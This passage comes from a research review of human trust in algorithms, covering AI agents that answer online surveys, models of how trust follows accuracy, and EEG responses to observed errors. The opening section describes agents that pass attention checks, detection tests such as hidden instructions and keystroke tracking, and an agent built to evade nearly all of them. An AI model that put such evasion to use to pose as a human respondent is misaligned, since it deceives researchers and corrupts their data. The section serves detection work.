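All of these checks depend on the respondent being a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, tested an AI agent that answers surveys by itself. The agent passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which is not surprising, because language models are good at following instructions. As *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* (2026) points out, researchers designed these safeguards to catch inattention and misunderstanding, not an adversary that adapts.

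*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) examines how many survey respondents are AI agents. The researchers gave a survey containing 12 tests to AI agents, to respondents on seven online platforms and to 211 people they verified as human by meeting them in person. Five of the tests each caught many agents and wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the verified humans. The ordinary attention check was not one of the five. Together, the five tests flagged 2.4% of the verified humans, 6% of respondents on Prolific and 41% on Mechanical Turk. The Prolific rate was not significantly different from the rate for verified humans.

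However, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that Westwood and others overstate their case and conflate distinct risks. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that concluded "not yet". Both research teams include at least one employee of Prolific, which has an obvious interest in the answer. Zhang and colleagues found that far fewer respondents failed their tests on some platforms than on others, which suggests that the answer depends on the platform. The skin-lesion study used Prolific, so most of its participants were probably human, but its 97.6% pass rate does not show this.

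The tests that work look for differences in how people and machines complete a survey. The most effective one in Zhang and colleagues' study flagged answers with too few keystrokes, unnaturally fast or regular typing, or suspicious pasting. Another, the reverse shibboleth, sets a task that an AI can do but a person normally can't. A third hides instructions in transparent text, which software reads but people don't see. The remaining tests were reCAPTCHA, which scores how a visitor behaves on the page, and a second version of the hidden instructions. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) likewise found copying and pasting to be a fairly reliable sign of AI use, and recommends tracking keystrokes, asking open-ended questions and telling participants explicitly whether they may use AI. Checking only the finished text is less promising. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*,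 Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found that text detectors did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole respondent, although the agents still left behavioural traces.

None of these tests will work forever. An expert who knew all the tests and could practise on the survey built an agent that evaded every test except reCAPTCHA, which it did not attempt. Each run cost $6.23 and the survey paid only $1, so using the agent would have lost money. That deterrent will weaken as AI gets cheaper, and Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to keep varying their tests.

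Excluding suspected AI respondents can also bias the results. Zhang and colleagues asked participants how ethical it is to complete surveys with AI. Mechanical Turk respondents rated it significantly more acceptable than the verified humans did, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers removed everyone who had failed a test. They take this as evidence that AI responses can distort a survey. But they acknowledge that some of those who failed may have been people who looked up or pasted their answers, and such people may well think that using AI is fine. Removing them would change the average opinion even if no AI agent had taken part. A study of trust in algorithms has the same problem, since people who use a chatbot to complete surveys may trust algorithms more than most people do.

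The new tests also suit observation-only studies rather poorly. An observer may only watch and move a slider, so researchers would have to add a written question to use a typing test. A rapid review trial might block agents better, because an agent would have to detect an arrow shown for a fifth of a second and answer within two seconds. Researchers would need to test this by running agents through such a task. They would also need to score the trials where the algorithm erred separately, since an agent that always answered "correct" would usually pass with an algorithm that is 90% accurate too.

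## How fast and how closely does trust follow observed accuracy?

An attentive observer still has to judge the algorithm from a run of correct and incorrect decisions, and has often heard something about it beforehand. A simple model of learning describes how people should combine the algorithm's reputation with its record. People depart from this model in several ways, some of which depend on how they see the record and what the experimenter asks them.

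### Counting successes and failures

Suppose an observer believes that an algorithm has a fixed reliability but doesn't know what it is. A Beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), describes how plausible the observer finds each value between 0 and 1. Its mean, a/(a + b), is the observer's best estimate, and the sum a + b reflects how firmly they hold it. Each correct decision adds 1 to a and each error adds 1 to b. This update follows from Bayes' rule if the decisions are independent and the reliability stays constant.

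The starting values work as if the observer had already seen some decisions. Someone who hears that experts built the algorithm might start at Beta(9, 1), as if they had seen nine correct decisions and one error, and so expect 90% accuracy. Someone who hears that novices built it might start at Beta(5, 5) and expect 50%. These numbers are illustrative. The table shows what happens when both people watch an algorithm that is right 60% of the time.

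| Decisions watched | Correct | Estimate after "expert" story | Estimate after "novice" story | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 15 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| 160 | 96 | 0.618 | 0.594 | 0.024 |
| 480 | 288 | 0.606 | 0.598 | 0.008 |

After n decisions the gap is 0.40 × 10/(10 + n), however well the algorithm does, so it halves over the first ten decisions. On a 0-to-9 trust scale running from "never right" to "always right", the gap is 3.6 points at the start, 1.4 points after 15 decisions and 0.2 points after 160. The effect of a cover story can therefore fade within one long block, as it may have done in the flanker experiment, and still be clear in a study where people see only 15 forecasts.

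The story's effect also lasts longer when people believe it more firmly. If each story were worth 100 imagined decisions instead of ten, the observers would start at Beta(90, 10) and Beta(50, 50). Their estimates would still differ by 0.15 after 160 decisions and by 0.07 after 480. A researcher who collects ratings only at the end of long blocks can't tell a story people believed weakly from one that nobody believed. Collecting ratings before the first decision and after, say, 10, 20 and 40 decisions would show how much evidence it takes to outweigh the story.

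### When errors count for more

An error can lower trust in an algorithm more than a success raises it, even if the observer gives both the same weight. If an observer's belief about the algorithm's accuracy follows a Beta(9, 1) distribution, one more success raises the estimate from 0.90 to 0.91, while one error lowers it to 0.82. Before rounding, the drop is nine times the rise, because the observer already expected a success. Yang, Schemanske and Searle, in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), find that users' trust moves more after failures than after successes, but that alone doesn't show that people are unfair to machines.

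Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, offer a way to represent a real bias against errors. In their version of the model, each success adds a weight w_s to a, and each failure adds a different weight w_f to b. After s successes and f failures, the estimate is:

(a + w_s × s) / (a + b + w_s × s + w_f × f)

As the record grows, the starting values matter less and less. For an algorithm with reliability r, the estimate settles at:

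r × w_s / (r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f)

An observer who weighs successes and failures equally eventually estimates the algorithm's accuracy, r, correctly. If the weights are unequal, the estimate stays wrong however long the person watches. For example, a 90% accurate algorithm has nine successes for every failure, but an observer who counts each failure twice treats this as nine to two, or about 82% accuracy.

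| Weight of a failure relative to a success | Final estimate for a 90% algorithm | Final estimate for a 60% algorithm | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| 2 | 82% | 43% | 39 points |
| 3 | 75% | 33% | 42 points |

Someone who gives failures extra weight will underestimate both algorithms but see a bigger difference between them. This worsens their calibration but, at least for this pair, improves their resolution. The effect of the cover story also fades a little faster, because each error counts as more evidence. If failures count double, the observers who heard the "expert" and "novice" stories reach estimates of 0.58 and 0.45 after 15 decisions with nine correct, and 0.449 and 0.432 after 160 decisions.

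*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* reports that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, and suggests that this may be because they expect machines to be perfect. People would also underestimate reliability if they gave failures more weight than successes. A trust rating given at the end of a block can't show whether they do, because it isn't a percentage that can be compared with the automation's accuracy. Ratings after individual decisions are more useful because they show how much each success or failure changes trust.

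Guo and Yang collected trust ratings from 39 people who each completed 100 trials of a simulated surveillance mission. These people used the automation, steering four drones with a joystick and searching the drones' images for threats while the drones raised alerts that were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. The model's fitted weights were generally larger for failures than for successes. Its predictions of reported trust had a root mean square error of 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. The model was given each person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that, which made the predictions easier.

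The model didn't fit everyone. Guo and Yang sorted participants into three types: "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust moved with the drones' performance and then settled; "oscillators", whose trust kept swinging; and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low. Average trust in such a group can look like gradual learning even though some members learned nothing.

### Recent decisions count for more

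If people simply count successes and failures, the order shouldn't matter. Ten failures should leave the same impression whether they come before or after 90 successes. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, tested this assumption by fitting the counting model and its rivals to data from 240 students. The students classified ships using an automated aid, so they too were users. After each ship, they saw the right answer and estimated the probability that the aid would be right next time.

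Among the 83% of students whose data clearly favoured one model, counting was the best model for no more than 9% in any condition. It did no better when the aid's reliability stayed at 75% throughout, although that condition should have suited it. This version of the model gave successes and failures equal weight, so the result doesn't rule out Guo and Yang's version. But unequal weights wouldn't have solved the main problem, which was that the students' estimates depended heavily on whether the aid had just been right.

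The more successful models correct the last estimate instead of keeping a count. In the standard delta rule, the new estimate equals the old one plus a fraction α of the surprise:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an error. Older decisions gradually lose influence. With α = 0.03, a decision loses half its weight after about 23 more decisions. The estimate of someone who learns this way remains about as noisy as an average of 66 decisions, however long they watch.

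The best model overall, which came first in seven of the eight conditions, ran two such learners at once, a slow one and a fast one. The person normally reports the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold. In one of these conditions, the average fitted values were 0.03 for the slow rate, 0.35 for the fast rate and 0.31 for the threshold. Suppose a person with these values starts with both estimates at 0.90 and sees the aid make an error. The slow estimate falls to 0.87 and the fast one to 0.59. The difference is just below the threshold, so the person reports 0.87. After a second error in a row, the estimates are 0.85 and 0.38, so the person switches to the fast one and reported trust drops sharply, to 0.38.

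Nobody has fitted these models to people who only watched. If observers learn in the same way, a rating at the end of a 160-decision block could depend noticeably on the last few decisions, so experimenters should record where in the block the errors occurred. The effect of the cover story would still fade. A slow learner with α = 0.03 would reduce an initial gap of 0.40 to 0.25 after 15 decisions and to 0.003 after 160. Counting models and error-correcting models both predict this fading, so it is poor evidence for any particular model.

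Many of the students fitted neither kind of model. The two delta rules together gave the best fit for between 26% and 61% of the clearly classified students, depending on the condition. In the condition where the aid's reliability dropped only slightly and then recovered, a model with no learning gave the best fit for 47%.

### The same record from an AI, a person and a die

In these experiments, people knew throughout that they were judging a machine. Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström (2025), in *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?*, asked whether people learn different things from the same record depending on who or what produced it. They recruited 900 people online and, as planned, dropped the fastest 5% and the slowest 5%, leaving 810.

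Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each marked as a success or a failure. One group was told that the outcomes came from an AI (ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot) predicting whether a share price would rise or fall. Another was told that they came from human forecasters doing the same task, and a third that they came from dice rolls, where a roll succeeded if it beat an unknown but fixed threshold. All three groups saw the same sequences. After each sequence, participants decided whether to "count on" the ninth outcome being a success, and they could earn a bonus for judging correctly. They were observers because they never used the predictions to pick shares.

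Half of the sequences had five or six successes out of eight. The other half were the same sequences with successes and failures swapped. Herold and colleagues measured each person's reaction as the share of mostly successful sequences they counted on minus the share of mostly unsuccessful ones. A person who always went with the more common outcome would score 1, and one who ignored the record would score about 0.

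| Source | Average reaction to more successes | Average reaction to later successes |
|---|---|---|
| Human forecasters | 0.608 | close to 0 |
| AI | 0.560 | close to 0 |
| Dice | 0.296 | −0.136 |

People clearly learned more from the forecasters' records than from the dice. In the fitted model, the chance of counting on the next outcome rose from just over 20% to about 80% for the AI and the humans, but only from about 40% to 65% for the dice. People reacted too weakly to the dice records, which were also informative. A run of successes suggested a low threshold, which makes the next success more likely. Participants seem to have associated dice with pure chance.

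Herold and colleagues conclude that people treat AI as "quasi-human", placing it between people and dice. The evidence that they place it below people is thin. A rank test using one score per participant found no significant difference between the AI and human groups (p > 0.186). A logistic regression on all 19,440 decisions did (p < 0.001), but it accounted only for differences in participants' overall optimism, not in how strongly they reacted to successes. Leaving out such differences tends to make a comparison between groups look more certain than it is. The rank test is therefore safer to rely on, and the difference was small anyway, at about five percentage points.

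The participants also showed no general distrust of AI. In every group, the median participant counted on 12 of the 24 outcomes. This gives a rough check on whether errors weighed more heavily than successes. A person who started out neutral and gave failures double weight would expect a success after six successes in eight but not after five, and so would count on only eight of the 24 outcomes. The typical participant counted on more, though optimism about the sources could have hidden some extra weight on failures.

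To study streaks, Herold and colleagues compared sequences with their exact reversals, such as one ending with four successes in a row and one starting with them. Belief in a "hot hand" would make people more confident after a late streak of successes, while the "gambler's fallacy", the belief that luck must even out, would make them less confident. The dice group showed the gambler's fallacy and counted on the next outcome about 14 percentage points less often when the successes came late. Reactions to the AI and human records were close to zero and didn't differ from each other (p = 0.767). In the regression, the AI group also showed a slight expectation of reversal, even when only streaks of success were included.

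This seems to conflict with the strong effect of recent decisions that Strickland and colleagues found, probably because people received the record differently. The students saw each success or failure as it happened and had to remember the earlier ones. Herold and colleagues displayed all eight outcomes together, so anyone could count them. If that is right, an observer who reads a table of an algorithm's past results will come closer to the counting model than one who watches the algorithm work, even if both see the same results. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show whether this explanation is correct.

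In a final stage, participants learned how many of their 24 judgments had been right and chose whether to judge an AI or a human source in one more sequence. Many sequences had occurred more than once in the original data with different ninth outcomes, so the researchers could, without lying to anyone, select outcomes that made the most common answers mostly right for some participants and mostly wrong for others. Among people who had judged human forecasters, 75% chose the AI after good results and 88% after bad ones. Among people who had judged the AI, 65% chose it again after good results and 47% after bad ones. The effect of the feedback on whether people stayed with the same source didn't differ significantly between the two groups. This choice isn't reliance, because participants were only choosing whose record to judge next.

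### When the algorithm gets better or worse

All the algorithms in the flanker experiment kept the same reliability throughout. *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people notice when reliability changes. Twenty students watched a robot arm in virtual reality sort coloured objects into two bins, taking four seconds for each. They had no other task. They pressed a button when they felt they understood how reliable the robot was. Its reliability then either stayed the same or changed to another of the three levels used (25%, 50% and 75%). The students kept watching until they felt confident about its current reliability, then reported an increase, a decrease or no change.

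Participants stopped early, after a median of five to seven objects depending on the condition. They were right 67% of the time when reliability had changed by 50 points, 48% when it had changed by 25 points and 36% when it hadn't changed. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33%.

Furuya and colleagues argue that simple counting would have detected changes in a robot's accuracy much better than students did. When a robot improved from 50% to 75%, it would sort at least four of the next six objects correctly 83% of the time, but students recognised the improvement only 50% of the time. This comparison is too generous to counting, because 34% of the robots that stayed at 50% would also sort at least four of six correctly. A fairer rule for robots that started at 50% would count two or fewer successes in six as a decrease, three as no change and four or more as an increase. It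 would be right 66% of the time across the three cases, compared with 40% for the students. The students therefore did worse than counting, although the rule has the advantage of using the robot's known starting accuracy.

Students who watched longer were more often right, and watching time accounted for about 44% of the variation in their accuracy. This is a correlation among only 20 people, and the more careful students may have been better at the task for other reasons. Still, fixing the number of decisions, as in the flanker experiment, probably makes observers look better informed than they would be if they could stop when they liked.

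The larger experiments on changing reliability come from a group at Dalhousie University in Canada, and they tested people who used an automated aid. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), participants briefly saw an image of blue and orange squares and decided which colour covered more of it. The split was always 51 to 49. The aid gave its recommendation before each image. Over six blocks of 50 trials, its accuracy rose from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other.

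Trust in the declining aid held steady at first and then dropped, while trust in the improving aid kept falling even as the aid became perfect. In a second experiment, the aid started out 70% reliable, reached 100% in the fourth block and stayed there. Trust rose until the fourth block and then levelled off. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that trust is hard to recover after a very poor start, and advise against introducing a system before its reliability reaches about 70%.

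The evidence doesn't fully support that advice. Participants received no feedback on a deliberately difficult task, so those who started with the 50% aid may have been unable to tell that it was improving. The 70% group also had more good experience with its aid, which was right 90% of the time over the whole experiment, compared with 75% for the aid that started at 50%.

Two follow-ups from the same laboratory changed the procedure. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) had people answer before seeing the aid's recommendation, then let them change their answer. Trust stayed flat both in the group of 40 whose aid improved and in the group of 40 whose aid declined. But the share of disagreements in which people switched to the aid's answer rose with the improving aid and fell with the declining one. This needn't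 mean that people sensed the change. When an accurate aid disagrees with someone, that person is usually wrong and may already be unsure, which would make them readier to switch.

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave 80 people the right answer after every trial, so they could see how good the aid was. The table shows how good two kinds of learner would think the improving aid was at the end of each block, if they started with no expectations. One counts every decision equally, and the other uses the delta rule with α = 0.03.

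| Block | Aid's accuracy | Estimate by counting | Estimate by delta rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 60% | 55% | 58% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% | 67% |
| 4 | 80% | 65% | 77% |
| 5 | 90% | 70% | 87% |
| 6 | 100% | 75% | 97% |

For the declining aid, the estimate would fall from 100% to 75% under counting and to 53% under the delta rule. Under counting, the two groups should start far apart and finish level, whereas under the delta rule the group that starts higher should finish lower.

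Trust didn't change detectably in either group, and people who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout. The size of that difference is less certain than the reported statistics indicate. With 80 people in two groups, the test should have 78 degrees of freedom, but Holland and Neyedli report 452, so they probably treated repeated ratings from the same person as if they came from different people. The lack of any visible change in trust is harder to dismiss, because the aid's accuracy changed by 50 percentage points.

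The students in Strickland and colleagues' data also saw the right answer every time, and on average their estimates did follow the aid's reliability up and down, with a lag. But they estimated the probability that the aid's next answer would be correct, while Holland and Neyedli's participants rated their agreement with the statement "I can trust the automated system" after every tenth trial. People may revise their estimate of how often a machine is right without revising their general attitude toward it. The students also faced sudden changes in reliability, which are easier to notice than steps of ten points. An experiment that asked the same observers both questions, with both sudden and gradual changes, could separate these explanations.

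## Can brain activity show trust while someone watches?

An observer's trust may shift with every decision an algorithm makes, and a brain recording might track these shifts without interrupting the observer. In the flanker experiment, de Visser and colleagues found a brain response that was larger when a reliable algorithm erred than when an unreliable one did. The response also rose with trust ratings. But a reliable algorithm's errors are rare, and people's brains tend to respond more strongly to rare events whether or not trust is involved.

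### Finding a response in the noise

Electroencephalography (EEG) records small voltages on the scalp produced by many brain cells acting at once. The response to a single event is only a few microvolts (millionths of a volt), and larger unrelated activity hides it. Researchers therefore take the stretch of recording around every event of the same kind, such as each time the algorithm's circle lit up on the wrong side, and average the stretches. Averaging largely cancels out the unrelated activity and leaves the event-related potential, or ERP.

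The remaining noise shrinks with the square root of the number of events, so averaging four times as many events halves it. De Visser and colleagues had about 43 usable errors per participant from each 90% algorithm and 173 from each 60% one, so their averages for the 90% algorithms' errors were about twice as noisy as those for the 60% algorithms' errors.

Researchers describe an ERP by its timing, its location on the scalp and whether its voltage is positive or negative. A negative voltage doesn't mean that the person has a negative feeling. If two kinds of event produce different ERPs, the brain handled them differently, but researchers have to infer what the difference means from the experiment's design.

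### Watching someone else make a mistake

When people press the wrong key in a task like the flanker task, a negative wave called the error-related negativity (ERN) peaks over the front and centre of the scalp within about 100 milliseconds. A positive wave, the error positivity (Pe), follows it. De Visser and colleagues treat the ERN as a sign of fast, automatic error detection and the Pe as a sign that the person has turned their attention to the error and is aware of it. Stites and colleagues note that researchers still disagree about what the two waves reflect.

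De Visser and colleagues adapted a 2004 experiment from the University of Nijmegen in the Netherlands, which tested whether watching another person make errors produces a brain response similar to the one that follows a person's own errors. Sixteen participants did the flanker task with joysticks, then watched an experimenter across the table do it. When the experimenter erred, the observers' brains also produced a negative wave, which peaked about 250 milliseconds after the experimenter's movement, compared with 80 milliseconds after a participant's own error. The Nijmegen researchers estimated that the response to people's own errors arose in the medial frontal cortex, near the middle of the front of the brain. The same location accounted for 92% of the scalp pattern when participants watched errors.

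The observers' motor cortex also began preparing the correct response before the experimenter moved. The observers had apparently worked out the answer themselves and could compare it with the experimenter's choice.

Researchers call the observer's versions of the two waves the observational error-related negativity (oERN) and observational error positivity (oPe).

### A larger response to the better algorithms' errors

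Both waves appeared when the algorithms erred, but they were smaller than after participants' own errors. Compared with a correct choice, a participant's own error shifted the early wave by about 10 microvolts and the later one by about 9. An algorithm's error shifted them by about 2 and 4 microvolts.

De Visser and colleagues predicted that both waves would be largest for errors by the reliable "expert" algorithm and smallest for errors by the unreliable "novice" one. The oERN averaged −0.01 microvolts after errors and 2.03 after correct choices (p = 0.008), but it didn't detectably differ between the reliable and unreliable algorithms. They suggest that the signal may have been too weak to show such a difference, so this result is poor evidence that reliability doesn't affect the oERN.

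The oPe did depend on reliability. The table shows the average voltage between 286 and 346 milliseconds after the algorithm's choice appeared.

| Algorithm | Decision | Share of that algorithm's decisions | Average voltage (microvolts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Error | 10% | 6.29 |
| 60% | Error | 40% | 3.61 |
| 60% | Correct | 60% | 1.23 |
| 90% | Correct | 90% | 0.20 |

The gap between errors and correct choices was 6.1 microvolts for the 90% algorithms and 2.4 for the 60% ones, a significant difference (p < 0.001). The cover story about the programmers had no detectable effect.

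De Visser and colleagues compared the waves with the trust ratings using a mixed-effects model, which allows for some people having larger brain responses than others. Higher trust went with a larger oPe (b = 1.01, p = 0.01) but not with a larger oERN (b = −0.16, p = 0.65). They call the oPe result direct evidence that awareness of errors is a critical mechanism in predicting trust.

The coefficient of 1.01 is probably in microvolts per standard deviation of trust, not per point on the trust scale. The standardised coefficient was only 0.18, which suggests that the researchers had rescaled the ratings. The 1.01 applies only to the first time participants watched each algorithm. The coefficients for the second and third viewings were about 1.7 and 1.8, although the increase was not statistically significant.

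The model accounted for 65% of the variation in the oPe, but little of that can be due to trust. The matching model for the oERN accounted for 55%, even though none of its predictors were significant. Both models probably captured mostly stable differences between people's brain responses.

### Trust or rarity?

In the table, the response grows steadily as the outcome becomes rarer. Even correct decisions drew a slightly larger response from observers of the 60% algorithms, where they were less common. De Visser and colleagues call the larger oPe for reliable algorithms "not surprising", because people attend more to unexpected events.

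The rarity of errors could also explain the link with trust. Suppose every observer rates the 90% algorithms 7 and the 60% algorithms 4, and that errors produce 6.29 and 3.61 microvolts purely because of how often they occur. In an analysis that pools all the ratings, each extra point of trust would go with an extra 0.89 microvolts. But the rating would add no information about a person's oPe beyond which algorithm they had watched. The model that de Visser and colleagues report can't rule this out, because it included trust, the round of viewing and their interaction, but not the algorithm's reliability.

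Even if the oPe reflects surprise, it could still be a sign of trust. If trusting an algorithm means expecting it to be right, people who trust it more should be more surprised when it is wrong. This is reasonable, especially because participants rated only their trust in the algorithm's ability. But rare events also produce large responses when there is nothing to trust. In the oddball task, people watch a stream of items for an occasional target, and the rarer the target, the larger a late positive wave called the P300. To be a useful measure of trust, the oPe would have to provide information that a count of the algorithm's errors does not.

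### Designs that could separate them

The existing data would allow two tests. The simpler one is to add reliability to the model, or preferably the number of errors each observer saw, and check whether trust still predicts the oPe. The other is to compare "expert" and "novice" algorithms of equal reliability during the first viewing only, when the cover stories may still have affected trust. The published analysis combined all three viewings, by which time little difference in trust remained. The first-viewing comparison would be noisy, though, because it would have only about 14 usable errors per person from each 90% algorithm.

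A new experiment could vary trust while keeping the error rate the same. Observers might learn that one of two algorithms was built to favour its maker's interests, then watch both err on 20% of trials. If they trusted that algorithm less but expected as many errors from it as from the other, a difference in the oPe would suggest that it depends on more than how rare errors are. The experimenters would have to ask about trust and expected errors separately to know whether the manipulation had worked.

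*Effects of trait empathy and expectation on the processing of observed actions* measured observers' expectations and their empathy. Expectation was related to the size of their ERPs, and adding empathy explained no significant further variation. Researchers could run the same analysis with trust in place of empathy.

Testing an algorithm that is usually wrong would help show whether the oPe is a response to errors or just to rare events. In the 2018 experiment, every algorithm's errors were rarer than its correct choices. If an algorithm were right only 30% of the time, the oPe should be larger after correct choices if it responds to rarity, and larger after errors if it responds to errors. Somon, Campagne and colleagues (2022), in *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision*, describe a similar virtual-reality experiment by Pezzetta and colleagues, in which an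 avatar's actions were wrong 70% of the time. Errors still increased theta activity, a slow brain rhythm, over the front of the scalp, so surprise alone can't account for every brain response to an observed error. But theta activity is a different measure from the oPe.

### When researchers held reliability constant

Stites and colleagues calculated the relationship between trust and brain responses separately for each of their four simulated models, so everyone in a given comparison had watched a model with the same reliability. This removes the main problem with the earlier analysis. None of the four correlations between trust and the oPe was significant, and three were negative. However, with 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be significant even before correcting for multiple tests, so a modest relationship could have gone undetected.

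The brain responses only partly matched those from 2018. Errors produced an oPe, but it was no larger for the 90% models than for the 60% ones, and there was no detectable oERN. Inattention probably doesn't explain this, because participants answered 93% to 97% of review trials correctly. Stites and colleagues used letters instead of arrows and showed the model's answer in the centre of the screen instead of at one side, but they are unsure whether these changes mattered.

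A later positive wave at the back of the head, 500 to 700 milliseconds after the model's answer, did depend on reliability. It was larger for errors by the 90% models, and Stites and colleagues compare it to the P300. In both experiments, observers' brains responded more strongly to a reliable algorithm's errors, but the effect appeared in a different wave in each.

This later wave was related to trust in one of the four comparisons, for a 60% model that did better on one letter than the other. The correlation was negative (r = −0.486), so people with larger responses to errors trusted the model less. The reported p-value is 0.032 after correction, but a two-sided test corrected for all four models would give about 0.064, so the result is too uncertain to rely on. The direction is plausible, though, because people who notice errors more may well think less of the algorithm. If so, a larger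 response could go with less trust among people who watched the same algorithm, but with more trust when researchers compare different algorithms.

The same 60% model provides a better test, because participants trusted it less on its worse letter. If the brain responses measured trust in each kind of decision, they should have differed between the letters, but Stites and colleagues found no difference in either the oPe or the later wave. This also counts against a simple rarity explanation, unless observers' brains tracked the model's overall error rate rather than its error rate for each letter.

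### The same error rate with a different response

Weller, Schwarz and colleagues (2018), in *My mistake?*, showed that the oPe can change when the frequency of errors does not. Their participants believed they were working with an experimenter in another room. On some trials they pressed one of four keys to tell the experimenter which response to make. On others the computer picked the response and they only watched. In fact, the computer controlled all the experimenter's supposed responses and made errors on 20% of trials of each kind. Weller and colleagues analysed 22 people, after excluding five who doubted the story and five others for technical problems or poor error counts.

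The oERN was about the same in both conditions, but the oPe was larger when the supposed experimenter got a command wrong (p = 0.008). Participants' next key press was 58 milliseconds slower after an error on a commanded trial and 14 milliseconds slower after an error they had only watched.

Rarity can't explain this difference, and trust probably can't either. The two kinds of trial were mixed at random and involved the same partner, so participants had no obvious reason to trust that partner more on one kind than the other. Weller and colleagues think people monitor others more closely when it matters whether their own commands are carried out. If so, an observer with no involvement in the outcome may show a smaller oPe than someone who has delegated a task to the algorithm, even if both trust it equally.

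In *Human or not human?* (2019), an earlier experiment by Somon and colleagues, participants supervised what they took to be a person or an automated system doing a version of the flanker task. Errors by either one produced a negative brain wave followed by a positive one, but the positive wave was smaller for the system. Responses to both kinds of error were weaker when the task was harder.

The 2018 experiment implies that a smaller positive wave should mean people trusted the system less. Somon and colleagues later suggested almost the opposite, that people may be complacent about automation and so monitor it less. Stites and colleagues cite a similar interpretation of a gambling experiment in which people responded less strongly to a friend's results than to a stranger's, supposedly because they felt less need to monitor a friend. On its own, a weak response could therefore mean either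 low trust, because the observer expected the error, or high trust, because the observer had stopped checking.

Perez-Osorio and colleagues conclude from their 2025 experiment that working or competing with an AI produces brain activity similar to that found with people. But both groups were paired with an algorithm, so their abstract includes no direct comparison with a human partner to weigh against the smaller response found in 2019.

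The pattern may not hold outside simple tasks. In a 2022 experiment by Somon and colleagues, 18 people supervised a flight simulator that chose whether to steer left or right around obstacles. The simulator chose wrongly 40% of the time, the same error rate as the worse algorithms in the flanker experiment. The researchers expected errors to produce larger waves than correct choices, but errors produced smaller ones. Anyone using the oPe to measure trust in a cockpit would first have to establish whether larger or smaller waves meant more trust there.

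Using brain activity to detect whether people notice errors looks more promising than using it to measure trust. De Visser and colleagues describe a system that detected a person's brain response to a robot's error and made the robot change its target mid-reach. It only had to detect that the person had noticed a mistake. Stites and colleagues likewise suggest using the oPe to find out which errors people notice, which is useful even if it doesn't show how much they trust the algorithm.

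### A trust signal before the AI has answered

All these experiments let observers see whether a decision was wrong. In *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias*, a preprint reviewed by the journal *eLife*, Roeder looked for signs of trust when observers couldn't see this. Thirty-four participants judged whether pictures of faces were real or AI-generated, then saw what they believed was an AI's independent verdict. The experimenters had programmed the verdicts to agree with each participant 75% of the time. Participants rated the AI's reliability after every block.

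Disagreement produced a negative wave followed by two positive ones. The larger positive wave was about 3 microvolts above the level for agreement. This pattern resembles the response to an observed error, but the finding has the same weakness as the flanker results, because disagreement was only a third as common as agreement.

Roeder's group also looked for brain activity that varied with changes in the reliability ratings. They found it between about 680 and 350 milliseconds before the AI's verdict appeared, while participants were still making up their own minds, so it can't have been a reaction to that verdict. The activity may have reflected how confident people were in their own judgment, which may have influenced how they rated an AI that agreed or disagreed with them.

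All three reviewers questioned what the experiment measured. One argued that it didn't involve cooperation and only tested the effect of a mismatch between two independent decisions. Another pointed out that participants were right only about half the time, as if guessing, and that the disagreements were random and so uninformative. The reviewer said this made it hard to tell how far the task measured trust. The third noted that the experiment didn't compare the AI with any other source, so the responses might occur with any uncertain feedback.

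Roeder's group replied that it mattered whether participants took the task seriously and believed in the AI, and planned to add evidence from interviews, questionnaires and response times. This evidence could show that participants were sincerely judging an AI, but it wouldn't answer the third reviewer's objection. To answer it, the group would need to show other participants the same verdicts under a different label, such as another person's guesses or a random draw, and check whether the brain responses changed along with the trust ratings.

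## What happens when observers cannot tell whether the algorithm is right?

Most people who watch an algorithm check moles for cancer can't tell when it is wrong. Unless someone tells them the diagnosis, they have to base any trust rating on something other than how often the algorithm was right.

### Fifteen moles and no diagnoses

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura and colleagues asked 418 UK adults to judge an AI's assessments of 15 images of skin lesions. The display came from a research tool that Katzke, Yalçıner and colleagues built to compare people's trust with an AI's performance (*SkinSplain*). Beside each image, participants saw a melanoma score from 0 to 100 for how strongly the AI leaned towards melanoma over a harmless mole. A reliability score showed how closely the image resembled those the AI had learned from, and a heat map marked the parts of the image that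 most influenced the AI.

The researchers knew every diagnosis but showed participants none of them, so participants never learned whether the AI was right about a particular mole. The researchers did describe the AI's overall accuracy in everyday terms. They also taught participants a rule of thumb for spotting melanoma from a mole's asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and changes over time, which let them form a rough opinion of their own.

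Each participant received one of five introductions at random.

| Introduction | What participants saw beforehand |
|---|---|
| Low information | No example predictions |
| Positive examples | Two confident predictions |
| Negative examples | Two unconfident predictions |
| Full disclosure | One confident and one unconfident prediction |
| Limitations | The same as full disclosure, plus a demonstration that rotating, blurring or brightening an image can greatly change the prediction |

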